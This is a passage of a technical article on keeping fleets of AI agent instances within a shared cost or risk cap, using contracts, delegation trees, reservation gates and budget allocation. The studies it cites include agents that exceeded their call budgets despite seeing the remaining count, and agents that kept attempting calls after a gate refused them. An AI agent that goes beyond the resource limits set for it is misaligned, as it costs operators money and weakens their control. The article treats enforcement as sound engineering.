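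### The contract for a missing instance

Often most of a fleet is already running, and the designer wants to know what to require of the next instance. The *quotient* of two contracts gives the answer. If C = (A, G) is the contract for the whole system and C_1 = (A_1, G_1) is the contract for the existing part, then C/C_1 is the least demanding contract for the missing part that still makes the whole meet C. In canonical form,

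C/C_1 = (A ∩ G_1, (G ∩ A_1) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G_1)).

*Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, by Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, derives this formula and explains that the missing component may assume whatever the whole system may assume, and also that the existing part will keep its guarantee. In return, the missing component must deliver the whole system's guarantee and make sure that the existing part's assumption holds.

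For the two instances with a shared cap of 20 writes, the formula produces a limit on requests automatically. The existing contract for instance 1 assumes that it receives at most 2 requests. The quotient therefore requires instance 2 to send at most 2 requests and to keep total writes within 20, as long as instance 1 keeps its contract.

In the running example, suppose 99 instances already have budgets of 11.5 units each, and let S be their total charge. They guarantee S ≤ 1,138.5 without assuming anything. The quotient then requires the hundredth instance to ensure S + c_100 ≤ 1,150 on every day when the others keep that guarantee. If it cannot see S, it has to allow for the highest possible value, which leaves it the same fixed budget of 11.5 units.

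If the hundredth instance can see S, the quotient allows it to use more. If the others finish the day at 1,000 units, it may use 150, but only once it knows they have finished. If it uses 50 units in the afternoon, when S is 1,000, the others can still go up to 1,138.5 without breaking any promise, which would bring the total to 1,188.5 and exceed the cap. To use more than 11.5 units safely before the day ends, the hundredth instance needs the others to give up part of their remaining budgets first.

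The quotient also relies entirely on the existing part meeting its guarantees. For designers who want a backup, Íncer Romeo and colleagues define a *lower quotient*, a contract that must hold even if the existing part fails to meet them. For the hundredth instance, it would require both S ≤ 1,138.5 and a total of at most 1,150. An ordinary instance can't guarantee that because it doesn't control what the others spend, but an enforcement point that every charge has to pass through could.

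### Finding contracts that fit together

The limit of 2 requests in the worked case was given in advance. In a larger system, somebody has to find the numbers, and each guarantee has to be strong enough for every contract that relies on it. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) point out in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that finding contracts is much harder than using them, especially when the contracts depend on each other in a circle. They leave the numbers adjustable and measure how far the contracts are from fitting together.

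A small example shows how this works. Suppose each of two instances makes up to 6 writes of its own, plus at most 2 more for every 5 writes the other has made, because it checks a sample of the other's work. Let a_1 be the number of writes that instance 1 assumes instance 2 will make, and a_2 the reverse. Instance 1 can then guarantee at most 6 + 0.4a_1 writes, and instance 2 at most 6 + 0.4a_2. The contracts fit when each guarantee is within what the other instance assumes. The total mismatch is

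V = max(0, 6 + 0.4a_2 − a_1) + max(0, 6 + 0.4a_1 − a_2).

If both instances assume 8, both can guarantee only 9.2, so V = 2.4. If both assume 9, both guarantee 9.6 and V falls to 1.2. If both assume 10, both guarantee 10 and V is zero, so the contracts fit. The total of 20 writes is within the cap. Checking comes after writing, so the induction over steps applies here too.

V is *convex*, so it has no low points other than the lowest. A search that keeps moving downhill will therefore approach a set of contracts that fit, if one exists. None would exist if, for example, every write by one instance caused a full write by the other, because each would then need 6 + a ≤ a, which no number satisfies.

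Ghasemi and colleagues apply the same idea to networks of linear control systems, modelling the neighbours' influence on each subsystem as a disturbance of limited size. Their assumptions and guarantees are sets in many dimensions, so they measure the mismatch by how far each subsystem's set of possible effects extends beyond the set assumed in its neighbours' contracts. They prove that this measure is also convex. In the journal version, *Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2022) adjust the contracts step by step. Each subsystem solves its own small optimisation problem, and the solution also shows how much a slight change in each contract would help. Adding these results gives the direction for the next adjustment. They tested the method on a system with tens of thousands of dimensions.

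The method requires linear systems with known coefficients. An operator will rarely know how strongly one AI instance's work affects another's, and last month's average doesn't limit how strong that effect can be. A coefficient like 0.4 is safe to use only if something enforces it, for example by allowing at most 2 checks for every 5 writes.

### Choosing among certified contracts

In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) search a finite list of contracts instead of a continuous range. They study teams of agents that learn by trial and error, each with a *shield*, a filter that blocks unsafe actions. In their opening example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. A shield that allows an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does must restrict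 both agents to 0. But if a contract requires agent 2 always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

If two agents share a cap of 1 unit and every action uses 1 unit, equal budgets of half a unit prevent either agent from acting, while budgets of 1 and 0 let one of them act.

Adalat and colleagues give each agent an obligation and let it assume that all the others meet theirs. They then check all the obligations together against a finite model of the environment, looking for permissions under which no combination of allowed actions can break an obligation. If they find such permissions, the circular assumptions are justified. An earlier method by Brorholt and colleagues avoided circular assumptions by ordering the agents and letting each rely only on the guarantees of those before it.

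During training, a learning algorithm chooses the contract that earns the team the most reward. Every contract it can choose has already passed the check, so a poor choice can reduce the team's reward without violating the safety guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the finite model captures everything relevant to safety, which is hard to achieve for agents that act through open-ended tools.

### Contracts with degrees of success

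The contracts described so far are either kept or broken. Dewes and Dimitrova (2025), in *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, allow a requirement to be partly satisfied and give it a score between 0 and 1. The overall score combines one local requirement for each agent with a shared safety requirement, and the system must reach the best score that its circumstances allow.

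Their main example has three vehicles. Two can bring goods to a construction site, and the third provides a video feed. Each vehicle's local requirement counts for a sixth of the score, and the shared duty to answer calls counts for half. If calls and bad weather never stop, the best possible score is 5/6. The vehicles can reach it if both goods vehicles travel in bad weather, which reduces each one's local value to 1/2. They can also reach it if one goods vehicle gives up its rest periods at the base and scores 0 while the other scores 1. A contract lists which of these divisions it allows and adds assumptions and guarantees that coordinate the agents. An AI fleet's budgets could likewise be a list of permitted divisions of the cap instead of a single division.

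Dewes and Dimitrova prove that a system that satisfies such a contract meets the overall requirement. They also prove the converse, that every system that meets the requirement satisfies some such contract. Older methods often lack this second property. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* reports that several sound rules cannot prove some true statements, mostly about liveness but sometimes about safety. The converse is of limited help, because the contract in the proof describes each agent's exact program. A system that fails a particular contract may still meet the overall requirement, because the contract may be stricter than necessary.

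The tests compared checking the agents separately against contracts with checking the whole system at once. They ran on a laptop with a 30-minute limit.

| System | Agents | With contracts | Recheck after changing one agent | Whole system at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 3 | 329 s | 24 s | over 30 min |
| Synchronised response | 3 | 439 s | 10 s | over 30 min |
| Collaborative tasks, larger | 6 | 156 s | 13 s | 289 s |
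| Collaborative tasks | 4 | 50 s | 4 s | 34 s |
| Helping robots | 5 | 15.7 s | 3.1 s | 9.1 s |
| Helping robots | 3 | 1.5 s | 0.2 s | 1.3 s |

Contracts helped on the three hardest cases and slowed down the three easiest. The gain was clearest when only one agent had changed. The check was then 5 to 44 times faster than repeating it for every agent. The agents were finite-state programs in groups of at most six, and each could observe everything the others did. The results support dividing up the verification, but they don't show that this would work for a hundred language-model instances. For those, the practical choice is a guarantee simple enough for a program outside the model to enforce, such as c_i ≤ b_i.

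### Budgets passed down a tree

Instances often start other instances. An orchestrator may pass parts of its budget to several workers, which may in turn pass on parts of theirs. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a tree stays within the budget at its root. Each budget has six limits, on iterations, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs, and the proof applies to each limit separately.

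Let agent A have budget b_A, and let c_A be what A itself uses, leaving out the agents it starts. The *delegation constraint* requires

c_A + (the sum of the budgets of A's children) ≤ b_A.

Talluri and colleagues also require c_A ≤ b_A for every agent, which a program that tracks each agent's usage is supposed to ensure. They then prove by induction, from the bottom of the tree to the top, that A and everything below it use at most b_A in total.

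- An agent with no children uses c_A in total, which is at most b_A.
- If the claim holds for all of A's children, the total for A's part of the tree is at most c_A plus the children's budgets. By the delegation constraint, this is at most b_A.

In the running example, ten orchestrators with nine workers each make up the fleet of 100. Each orchestrator receives 115 units, keeps 11.5 for itself and gives 11.5 to each worker. The ten trees together stay within 1,150.

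The constraint has to include the orchestrator's own use. Talluri and colleagues first try the proof with a weaker rule, that the children's budgets must fit within the parent's, but this proves only a limit of c_A + b_A. Under that rule, each orchestrator could hand out all 115 units and then use another 115 itself, so the fleet could reach 2,300. In their own example, an orchestrator with 30 iterations and 100 tool calls gives its three children exactly 30 iterations and 100 calls between them, so it can satisfy the full constraint only if it uses no iterations or calls itself.

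The method is attractive partly because a program can check the tree before any model runs, in time proportional to the number of agents and links. Because nobody knows at that point how much the orchestrator will use, the check has to reserve a fixed amount for it, like the 11.5 units above, and the system has to hold the orchestrator to that amount later.

Retries must also fit within the budget. Talluri and colleagues deduct them from the parent's budget, which amounts to treating each retry as another child. If a worker fails after using 8 of its 11.5 units, its replacement can have the remaining 3.5. A fresh budget of 11.5 is safe only if the orchestrator has at least 8 more units available.

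The theorem rests on three stated assumptions. Every tool call has a fixed, known cost, every search through the code ends within a fixed depth, and an agent has finitely many possible actions at each step. The assumption about costs is the least realistic, because the number of tokens a model produces varies from run to run. Talluri and colleagues note that with random costs the theorem limits only the expected total, and they add a bound on the chance of a large overrun. If each of n steps uses at most M tokens, the chance of exceeding the budget by t tokens or more is at most

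exp(−2t² / (nM²)).

They describe this as vanishingly small for the budgets they use, with M = 6,000. That is true for large budgets, but for their smallest, 5 iterations and 10,000 tokens, the bound on the chance of using at least twice the budget is about 0.33, which is little protection. For their standard budget of 15 iterations and 100,000 tokens, the bound is unnecessary because the worst case, 15 iterations of 6,000 tokens each, comes to only 90,000 tokens, which guarantees that the budget is met.

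The proof has a more basic gap in the condition c_A ≤ b_A. Talluri and colleagues treat it as a property of their tracking program, but their published algorithm tests the limits only at the start of each iteration and records tool calls after running them. An agent that has used 14 of its 15 tool calls passes the test, and if the model's next response contains 5 more, the program runs them all and records 19. The induction then fails at its first step because this agent has exceeded its own budget. For the theorem to apply, the program has to check before running each call that the most the call could use is within the remaining budget.

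## Checking one instance against its budget

The proofs in the last section all require each instance to keep its charges within its budget, c_i ≤ b_i. An operator can try to ensure this in four ways: prove before the instance starts that it cannot use more than b_i; tell the model its budget; count charges after each action and stop the instance once the budget runs out; or, before allowing each action, reserve the most it could use. For an AI agent, only reserving the maximum guarantees that the instance stays within its budget, though this method usually leaves some of the budget unused.

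Overruns happen in practice. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two of four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 projects for building agents, along with 47 related entries such as requests for a missing budget feature. The largest loss among the 63 was about $2,150. Khan searched for projects and issues that mentioned costs, budgets or loops, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. A second person classified the same entries and mostly agreed with Khan about which were confirmed incidents, but much less about their causes.

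### Proving the cost in advance

Analysts can sometimes calculate an ordinary program's maximum resource use from its code. A loop that runs at most 5 times and uses at most 2 units each time cannot use more than 10 units, whatever its input. Khan contrasts AI agents with blockchain programs, where every instruction has a fixed price, so analysts can work out a limit before the program runs.

A call to a language model has no such fixed price. The charge depends on how the provider splits text into tokens, on the price list, and on the length of the reply, which is unknown until the model finishes. The number of calls isn't fixed either, because the model often decides whether to search again or retry a failed step. A proof about the model would have to cover every possible input, and nobody knows how to do that for a large language model.

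One can prove a limit for the program around the model. The 90,000-token figure in the last section, from 15 iterations of at most 6,000 tokens each, is one such limit. It holds only if something prevents a sixteenth iteration and cuts off each reply at 6,000 tokens. The proof is about the program that enforces those two limits, so it would be the same for any model.

### Telling the model its budget

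The easiest approach is to state the budget in the model's instructions and report the remaining amount as it works. Models respond to this. Ye and Tan cite a method called TALE that cut token use by 68% while lowering accuracy by less than 5%. But TALE's developers found that models often exceed the budget when it is tight, which is when the limit matters most.

Ye and Tan had a pair of agents write and review solutions to 70 programming problems under two sets of rules. One had no token limit and allowed six rounds of revision. The other had a limit of 50,000 tokens, allowed three rounds, and gave the agents regular updates on how many tokens remained. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The token limit is very unlikely to have caused this drop, because typical use was far below it, so the updates or the other restrictions must have. The restricted agents solved 37 of the problems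 and the unrestricted ones solved 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Heng separated information from enforcement in the TeamBench experiment. Each team had a planner, an executor that ran commands, and a verifier, and was supposed to make at most 20 calls in total to the tool that runs commands. Heng ran the same task five times under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Runs that exceeded 20 calls | Calls made |
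|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Live count shown, no enforcement | 4 of 5 | median 29 |
| Further calls refused after the team's 20th | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |
| Separate budgets of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | at most 20 |

Seeing the count lowered the agents' median from 70 calls to 29, but most teams still went over the limit. When the software refused calls beyond the limit, every team used exactly 20 and then attempted between 1 and 32 more.

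Refusing calls did not visibly lower the teams' scores. They averaged 0.874 for partial progress, compared with 0.860 without enforcement. Teams with separate budgets scored 0.960, but Heng had also switched off a sign-off check for them, so the two enforced arrangements are not strictly comparable. Five runs of one task with one model give only a rough idea of how often unenforced teams overspend. The zeros for enforced teams are more reliable because they follow from the refusal rules.

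### Putting the model behind a gate

A *gate* is an enforcement point outside the model that every charged action must pass through, and it allows or refuses each action the model proposes. Heng points out that safety does not depend on the quality of the model's proposals. If the gate tracks the remaining budget and checks every proposal against it, a weaker model has more proposals refused and makes less progress, but it cannot exceed the budget.

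This is why engineers verify the gate and not the model. A gate does simple arithmetic and can be a small program. Khan's whole enforcement library, for example, has about 1,180 lines of code. The operator can also change the model without verifying the gate again.

A gate protects the cap only if instances cannot bypass it. An instance with its own copy of a password or payment key can act without going through the gate, so in Ciliberto and colleagues' system only the Airlock can use the payment credentials.

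The gate also has to count the same thing as the cap. In an earlier round of 27 TeamBench runs, Heng tested a guard that made no difference to the pass rate, which was one in nine teams with or without it. The guard counted entries in an internal ledger that the task already limited, but the actual problem was shell commands, of which teams had issued between 22 and 67 against a limit of 20.

Finally, the gate must record exactly how many calls remain. If it records only whether any of the 20 calls are left, it cannot distinguish a team with ten calls left from a team with one. Only the first team has enough left for a request of five calls, so the gate can safely approve only one call at a time.

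### Counting after each action

Ye and Tan describe a monitor that adds up an agent's charges after each action and halts the agent once it reaches its budget. They argue that stricter enforcement within a single call is impossible with current services, because the final token count arrives only when the call ends. A call can therefore exceed the budget before the monitor halts the agent.

The possible excess is easy to calculate. Let m be the largest charge that a single action can have, and let s_i be what instance i has used so far. The gate allows another action whenever s_i < b_i. The instance's last action therefore starts from a total below b_i and adds at most m, so

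final total of instance i < b_i + m.

Adding this up over N instances whose budgets sum to B gives

fleet total < B + N·m.

So the fleet can exceed its cap by almost N·m. In the running example, suppose charges are whole units and the largest is 6. An instance that has used 11 of its 11.5 units may start one more action and finish at 17. If all 100 instances do this, the fleet uses 1,700 units, which is 550 over the cap and just short of N·m = 600.

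The excess is larger still if one check covers several actions. An instance that may start k actions after a single check can exceed its budget by almost k·m. For example, the algorithm by Talluri and colleagues can run five tool calls for an agent that has only one left.

Ye and Tan observed such an overshoot in a test with 50 research topics. For each topic, three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a reporter) worked in sequence, with budgets that could total at most 100,000 tokens. The next section describes the rules for dividing them. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. If the other two had budgets totalling 60,000 and used them in full, the trial would have used 116,000. Ye and Tan report zero violations across the 50 trials, meaning that the budgets never summed to more than the cap, although this agent exceeded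 its own.

Khan compared five existing ways of limiting an agent on a task that keeps retrying a failed step, with a cap of $0.02. Three of them limit the number of steps or turns, which is a poor substitute for limiting cost. The other two add up the cost after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 of their runs, while Khan's own software, which refuses a call in advance if it might not fit, never did. (Ye and Tan's software can also refuse calls in advance, and it stayed within the cap when Khan set it up that way.)

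Khan used a setting that makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so 30 runs of one arrangement are closer to one observation than to 30. Khan's software also produced no overruns in a further 160 runs, most of which had more varied output.

### Reserving the maximum first

Before an action runs, the gate sets aside budget equal to the action's maximum possible charge, and it settles this *reservation* after the action finishes. For each instance i, the gate keeps two totals: s_i, the charges for finished actions, and q_i, the reservations for actions still running.

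- Before an action that could use up to r units, the gate checks whether s_i + q_i + r ≤ b_i. If so, it adds r to q_i and lets the action start. If not, it refuses.
- When the action ends with an actual charge of a, the gate subtracts r from q_i and adds a to s_i.

Both s_i and q_i start at zero. The gate lets an action start only if s_i + q_i will stay within b_i. Settling an action changes the sum by a − r, which is never positive as long as the actual charge a is no more than the reservation r. So s_i + q_i ≤ b_i always holds. No running action has used more than its reservation, so the instance's real use is also at most b_i, however many actions it runs at once. The term N·m disappears, and the fleet stays within B.

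In the running example, an instance that has used 11 of its 11.5 units can no longer start an action that might use 6. If an agent with one tool call left asks for five, it gets one and the other four are refused. If the gate never receives an action's outcome, the action's reservation stays in place. The section on lost messages covers this case.

A simpler rule is to stop the instance as soon as less than m of its budget remains. This is just as safe if its actions run one at a time, but it treats every action as if it might be the largest.

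For a call to a model, the maximum has two parts. Let x be an upper estimate of the number of tokens in the request, y the limit that the caller sets on the length of the reply, and p_in and p_out the prices per token. The reservation is then

r = p_in·x + p_out·y.

For example, with x = 2,000 at $1 per million tokens and y = 500 at $5 per million, r is $0.0045. Khan proves that total spending stays within the cap if x is never too low, the provider enforces y, the prices don't change during the session, and the provider reports at least as much use as it bills for.

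### Budgets that nobody can copy

The gate must check the budget and record the reservation as one indivisible step. Khan demonstrated the danger of separating them with three workers that shared a budget of 60 units, each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. A call cost 23 units, so the budget had room for only two. The program checked the budget, waited for the model's reply, and only then recorded the charge, so all three workers checked the budget before any charge was recorded. In all 30 runs, all three calls went ahead and cost a total of 69 units. The program imitates an agent handing out work to several others at once, a pattern to which Khan attributes 11 of the 110 catalogue entries.

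A lock solves the problem by letting only one worker at a time check the budget and reserve part of it. With a lock, none of Khan's 30 runs exceeded the budget. Each reservation took 31 units, and the budget could not cover the 62 units needed for two, so only one worker could act.

But a programmer can forget the lock, so Khan looked for a way to make the faulty program impossible to build. The method uses *affine types*, whose values a program may use at most once and so cannot copy. The programming language Rust has such types, and its compiler enforces the rule before the program can run.

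In Khan's library, a budget is such a value. Spending from it uses up the old budget and returns a smaller one, and splitting it uses up the original and returns two budgets that add up to the same amount. Khan wrote the faulty program in Rust in three ways, by giving one budget to two workers, copying the budget, and using the original again after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three. A program can still lose a budget without spending it, which is safe because it can only lead to underspending.

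An instance cannot act if its fixed budget is smaller than the reservation for a single action. Splitting 60 units among three workers gave each one 20, less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so none of them could act. With 100 units, each worker had 33, and all three finished, using 69 units in total.

Affine types only prevent a program from counting the same budget twice. Enforcing the cap still depends on the subtraction the program does at runtime, and an ordinary counter with a correct lock performed equally well in Khan's tests. Seven or eight in ten of the incidents came from software written in Python, which has no affine types. A more basic limitation for a fleet is that the compiler checks one program at a time, so it cannot stop two instances on different machines from each holding a copy of the same budget.

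### What reservation costs

Reservation avoids overspending, but it sometimes refuses actions that would have fit within the budget. Suppose an instance with 11.5 units takes actions that could each use up to 6 units but actually use 1. After six actions it has 5.5 units left, and the gate refuses the seventh because it could use 6. If all 100 instances stop at this point, 550 units remain unused. Counting usage only after each action, with the same 6-unit maximum, could have let the fleet exceed its cap by 550 units.

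Better estimates of the maximum reduce this waste. Khan compared three ways of making them.

| Estimate | Amount reserved, as a multiple of actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the request in bytes, with a safety margin | 2.51 median, 6.20 mean | negligible |
| Adaptive version of the same estimate | 2.11 median | negligible |
| Exact token count | about 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

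The large gap between the median and the mean for the byte-based estimate shows that some calls reserve far more than they need. The exact count covers only the request. The gate still has to reserve for the longest possible reply, so the multiple would be higher for calls whose replies are well short of their limit.

Settling each reservation matters as much as estimating it. Khan added the library to an agent framework called Rig and gave one agent 40 tasks under a cap of $0.05. The gate allowed 22 tasks, which cost $0.0404 in total, and refused 18. Reservations averaged 5.64 times the actual cost, but the agent could still use about 81% of its budget because the gate returned the unused part of each one. The tasks cost about $0.0018 each, so a typical reservation was about $0.0104, and the $0.0096 left at the end was too little for another.

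The safety margin is based on measurements rather than proof, so a new kind of request could exceed it. For one provider, the byte-based estimate doubles its initial figure, and in the worst case Khan observed, the true count was 1.88 times that figure. Khan compared the systems on only three kinds of task, all involving retries, and did not test agents that work with long documents, images or branching plans, which might need different margins.

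### Charges that the reservation misses

*Reasoning models* write intermediate text before their visible answer, and the provider charges for it even if the caller never sees it. Khan puts this hidden text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible reply and reports that the ordinary output limit does not cover it. If the gate reserves for 500 output tokens and the model also writes 10,000 hidden ones, the provider may bill for 10,500. The actual charge a then exceeds the reservation r, so settling can push the total past b_i and the proof no longer holds.

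Some providers let the caller limit the hidden tokens separately, and the gate can add the maximum cost of those tokens to the reservation. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 1,024 hidden tokens adds about 1.5 cents to each call. This restores the guarantee if the provider enforces the limit, but it makes reservations much less efficient. On tasks with extended reasoning, Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

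The gate also relies on the provider's usage report to settle a reservation, and that report can be wrong. Khan cites four cases from one framework in which usage figures were missing or incorrect, and simulates the effects of underreporting. When the provider reported half of the true use, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded a $0.02 cap, by 13.9% on average. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by 138% on average. Correcting the record against the actual bill after every three calls reduced the overruns in this second case to 593 sessions and 22.9%.

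A gate can avoid relying on the report by never returning the unused part of a reservation. But it then uses up the budget at the reserved rate, which is four to six times the real rate with Khan's default estimate. The instance with 11.5 units and reservations of 6 could act only once instead of six times.

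## Choosing fixed budgets and measuring what they waste

A gate can enforce any budget, so someone has to choose a budget for each instance. The fleet stays within its cap as long as the budgets sum to at most B, but how they divide the cap determines how much useful work the fleet can do. Even with the best fixed budgets, the gates refuse some actions that the cap has room for. In the running example, with equal budgets, they refuse about 13% of what the instances need.

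### Equal, proportional and negotiated shares

Ye and Tan give three rules for dividing a cap among N instances. Each rule first sets aside a reserve, R, typically 10–15% of the cap, for coordination and unexpected needs.

- **Equal:** every instance gets (B − R)/N. This suits a fleet whose operator doesn't know which tasks are harder.
- **Proportional:** instance i gets (B − R) × w_i / (w_1 + … + w_N), where w_i is the estimated complexity of its task.
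- **Negotiated:** instances request budgets, and a coordinator grants them up to a maximum. Instances may overstate their needs, which a later section covers.

Ye and Tan did not test the rules against each other, but a calculation shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose a fleet of 100 instances has the usual cap of 1,150 units and needs 1,000 on an average day. Twenty instances have long, predictable jobs that need an average of 30 units a day, with a standard deviation of 3. The other eighty have short, irregular jobs that need an average of 5 units a day, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

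Assume that needs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If an instance's need has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and its budget is μ + kσ, then the average amount refused is

σ × [φ(k) − k × P(Z > k)],

where Z is a standard normal variable and φ is its density. The normal distribution allows a few negative needs, but they hardly affect the results here. With no reserve, the fleet's average daily refusals are as follows.

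| Rule | Budget for a long job | Budget for a short job | Units refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11.5 | 11.5 | 370 |
| Proportional to average need | 34.5 | 5.75 | 55 |
| Equal chance of running out | 31.7 | 6.4 | 46 |

The last rule is the best possible if every unit of work is equally valuable. A little extra budget helps an instance only on days when it would otherwise run out, so the expected gain is proportional to the probability of running out. Under proportional budgets, that probability is 7% for a long job and 38% for a short one. Moving budget from long jobs to short ones therefore reduces refusals until both probabilities reach 28%. If needs are normally distributed, the probabilities are equal when every instance gets μ_i + kσ_i with the same k. The standard deviations sum to 260 and there are 150 units to spare, so k is 150/260, or about 0.58.

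If work is worth more at some instances than at others, the designer should choose budgets that make v_i × P(instance i runs out) equal across instances, where v_i is the value of a unit of work at instance i.

These calculations assume that an instance can use any fraction of a unit. If every action uses 6 units, a budget of 11.5 units covers one action and leaves 5.5 units unused, so 100 equal budgets allow only 100 actions. Giving 12 units to 91 instances and 6 units to the other nine takes 1,146 units and allows 191 actions. A designer should therefore round budgets to amounts that the instances can use in full, even if this makes the budgets unequal.

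### Dividing a failure probability

The same reasoning applies when the cap limits the chance that any instance fails. The union bound lets the designer divide that chance into unequal shares, and Ono and Williams developed methods for choosing them. In *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2008), they explain the idea with a racing driver who wants to finish quickly but accepts only a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Keeping the same distance from the wall everywhere is wasteful because driving close to it saves a lot of time at a corner and very little on a straight. The driver should therefore take most of the permitted risk at the corners.

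Their method, *iterative risk allocation*, starts with equal shares and improves them in rounds:

1. Find the best plan that keeps every part within its share of the risk.
2. Where the plan uses less risk than its share allows, lower the share part of the way towards the risk actually used.
3. Divide the risk this frees equally among the parts that are using their full shares, and plan again.

A round can never make the plan worse. The current plan still fits after the second step, because no share falls below the risk in use, and the third step only adds options.

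Suppose a fleet of 100 instances may have at most a 10^-3 chance of any failure, so each instance starts with a share of 10^-5. Sixty of them have easy tasks with a risk of only 10^-6. If the method lowers their shares halfway to that risk, to 5.5 × 10^-6, it frees 2.7 × 10^-4. Dividing this equally among the other forty raises each of their shares to 1.675 × 10^-5, and the sum is still 10^-3. If the easy tasks' risk stays the same in later rounds, each of the forty larger shares approaches 2.35 × 10^-5, more than twice its starting value.

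The method may stop before it reaches the best division. *Iterative Risk Allocation*, also by Ono and Williams, proves that choosing the shares is a convex problem when the system is linear, the disturbances are normally distributed, the cost is convex and the permitted chance of failure is at most 50%. A slower standard method is then guaranteed to approach the optimum. On 237 random problems, however, iterative risk allocation reached an average cost of 0.0906 in a third of a second, while two versions of the standard method took nearly half a minute to run 300 steps and reached slightly higher average costs of 0.0957 and 0.0978.

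The gain over equal shares is harder to judge. In a simulation by Ono and Williams, an underwater vehicle had to stay close to the seabed with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. Iterative risk allocation scored 55.2, where lower is better, and an older method that spread the risk evenly scored 99.3. But the older method's plan used almost none of the permitted risk, with less than a 0.001% chance of a collision, so much of its poor score must come from its overly cautious bound and not from the equal shares.

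When several agents share the risk, a price can replace the central planner. In Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, an auctioneer announces a price p for each unit of risk. Each agent i then chooses the amount of risk, Δ_i, that minimises

J_i(Δ_i) + p × Δ_i,

where J_i is the lowest cost the agent can achieve with that much risk. The auctioneer raises the price if the agents want more than the total allowed and lowers it if they want less. When demand matches supply, a little extra risk is worth the same to every agent, so no transfer between them would help. The argument requires diminishing returns from risk. It can fail if an agent needs a large amount before it can do anything at all.

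Ono and Williams simulated a water tanker and a reconnaissance aircraft fighting a forest fire with a total permitted failure chance of 0.1%. The simulation penalised the tanker's height 100 times as heavily as the other aircraft's, so flying low helped the tanker far more. The market allocated 99.2% of the risk to the tanker and 0.8% to the reconnaissance aircraft, and the total objective value was within 0.01% of a central planner's. With eight agents, the market took 37.5 seconds on average and the central planner took 318.5.

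This bargaining happens before the mission, so the agents don't need to exchange messages while they act. But each agent has to know how much risk its plans carry. An aircraft's designers can calculate this from a model of wind and steering errors. The operator of an AI fleet usually has only rough estimates of how likely an instance is to cause harm, and if those are wrong by a factor of ten, optimising the shares elaborately does little good.

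### The combinations that fixed budgets exclude

One way to measure what fixed budgets waste is to find the share of safe combinations they exclude. If two instances share a cap of 10, and we plot the first one's charge on the horizontal axis and the second one's on the vertical axis, the safe combinations fill a triangle with an area of 50. Budgets of 5 each allow only a 5-by-5 square inside it, with an area of 25, so they exclude half of the safe combinations, including 6 and 2, the case from the first section. Budgets of 7 and 3 would allow 6 and 2, but they exclude 5 and 5, and their rectangle has an area of only 21.

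With N instances, the safe region is the set of all combinations of charges that are never negative and sum to at most B. Its volume is B^N/N!. This can be shown by replacing the charges with their running totals, c_1, c_1 + c_2 and so on, which leaves volumes unchanged and turns each safe combination into a list of N numbers between 0 and B in increasing order. Only one of the N! possible orders is increasing, so these lists fill 1/N! of a cube with volume B^N.

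Fixed budgets allow a box with volume b_1 × b_2 × … × b_N. For a given sum, the product is largest when all the budgets are equal, so the largest box has volume (B/N)^N. Its share of the safe region is

N!/N^N.

| Instances | Share of safe combinations that equal budgets allow |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.04% |
| 100 | about 10^-40 % |

These figures exaggerate the practical loss because they are calculated as if every safe combination were equally likely. Most of the excluded region consists of days when a few instances use nearly the whole cap, which may never happen. Even on a day outside the box, each instance loses only the part of its need above its budget. In the running example, if needs are independent, the chance that none of the 100 instances needs more than 11.5 units is about 10^-21, but equal budgets still serve most of the demand.

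Every safe combination lies inside the box whose budgets equal its charges. The loss comes from having to choose the box before anyone knows what the instances will need.

### What equal budgets refuse in a day

If needs in the running example are independent, the fleet's total has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 5 × √100 = 50, so the cap of 1,150 is three standard deviations above the mean. If all instances draw on a shared pool, their total need exceeds the cap on about 0.13% of days, or roughly one day in two years.

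An equal budget of 11.5 is only 0.3 standard deviations above one instance's mean. Each instance therefore runs out on about 38% of days, and the average amount refused is

5 × (0.3814 − 0.3 × 0.3821) = 1.33 units,

or about 13% of its need. Across the fleet, the gates refuse 133 units a day and the instances use 867. The remaining 283 units of the cap are *stranded budget*, which is budget left unused at one instance while another is refused. (Over-reservation within an instance, described in the last section, would add to this.)

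Making each instance as reliable as the pool would take a much larger total budget. Three standard deviations above the mean is 25 units per instance, or 2,500 units for 100 instances. That is 1,500 units above average demand, while the pool needs 150 above average for the same reliability. The ratio is √100 = 10, because high and low needs partly cancel only when instances share a budget.

Even with 2,500 units, the fleet as a whole would be less reliable than with the pool. Each instance would run out on 0.13% of days, so at least one of the 100 would run out on about 13% of days. Reducing that 13% to 0.13% would take about 31 units per instance, or 3,100 in total.

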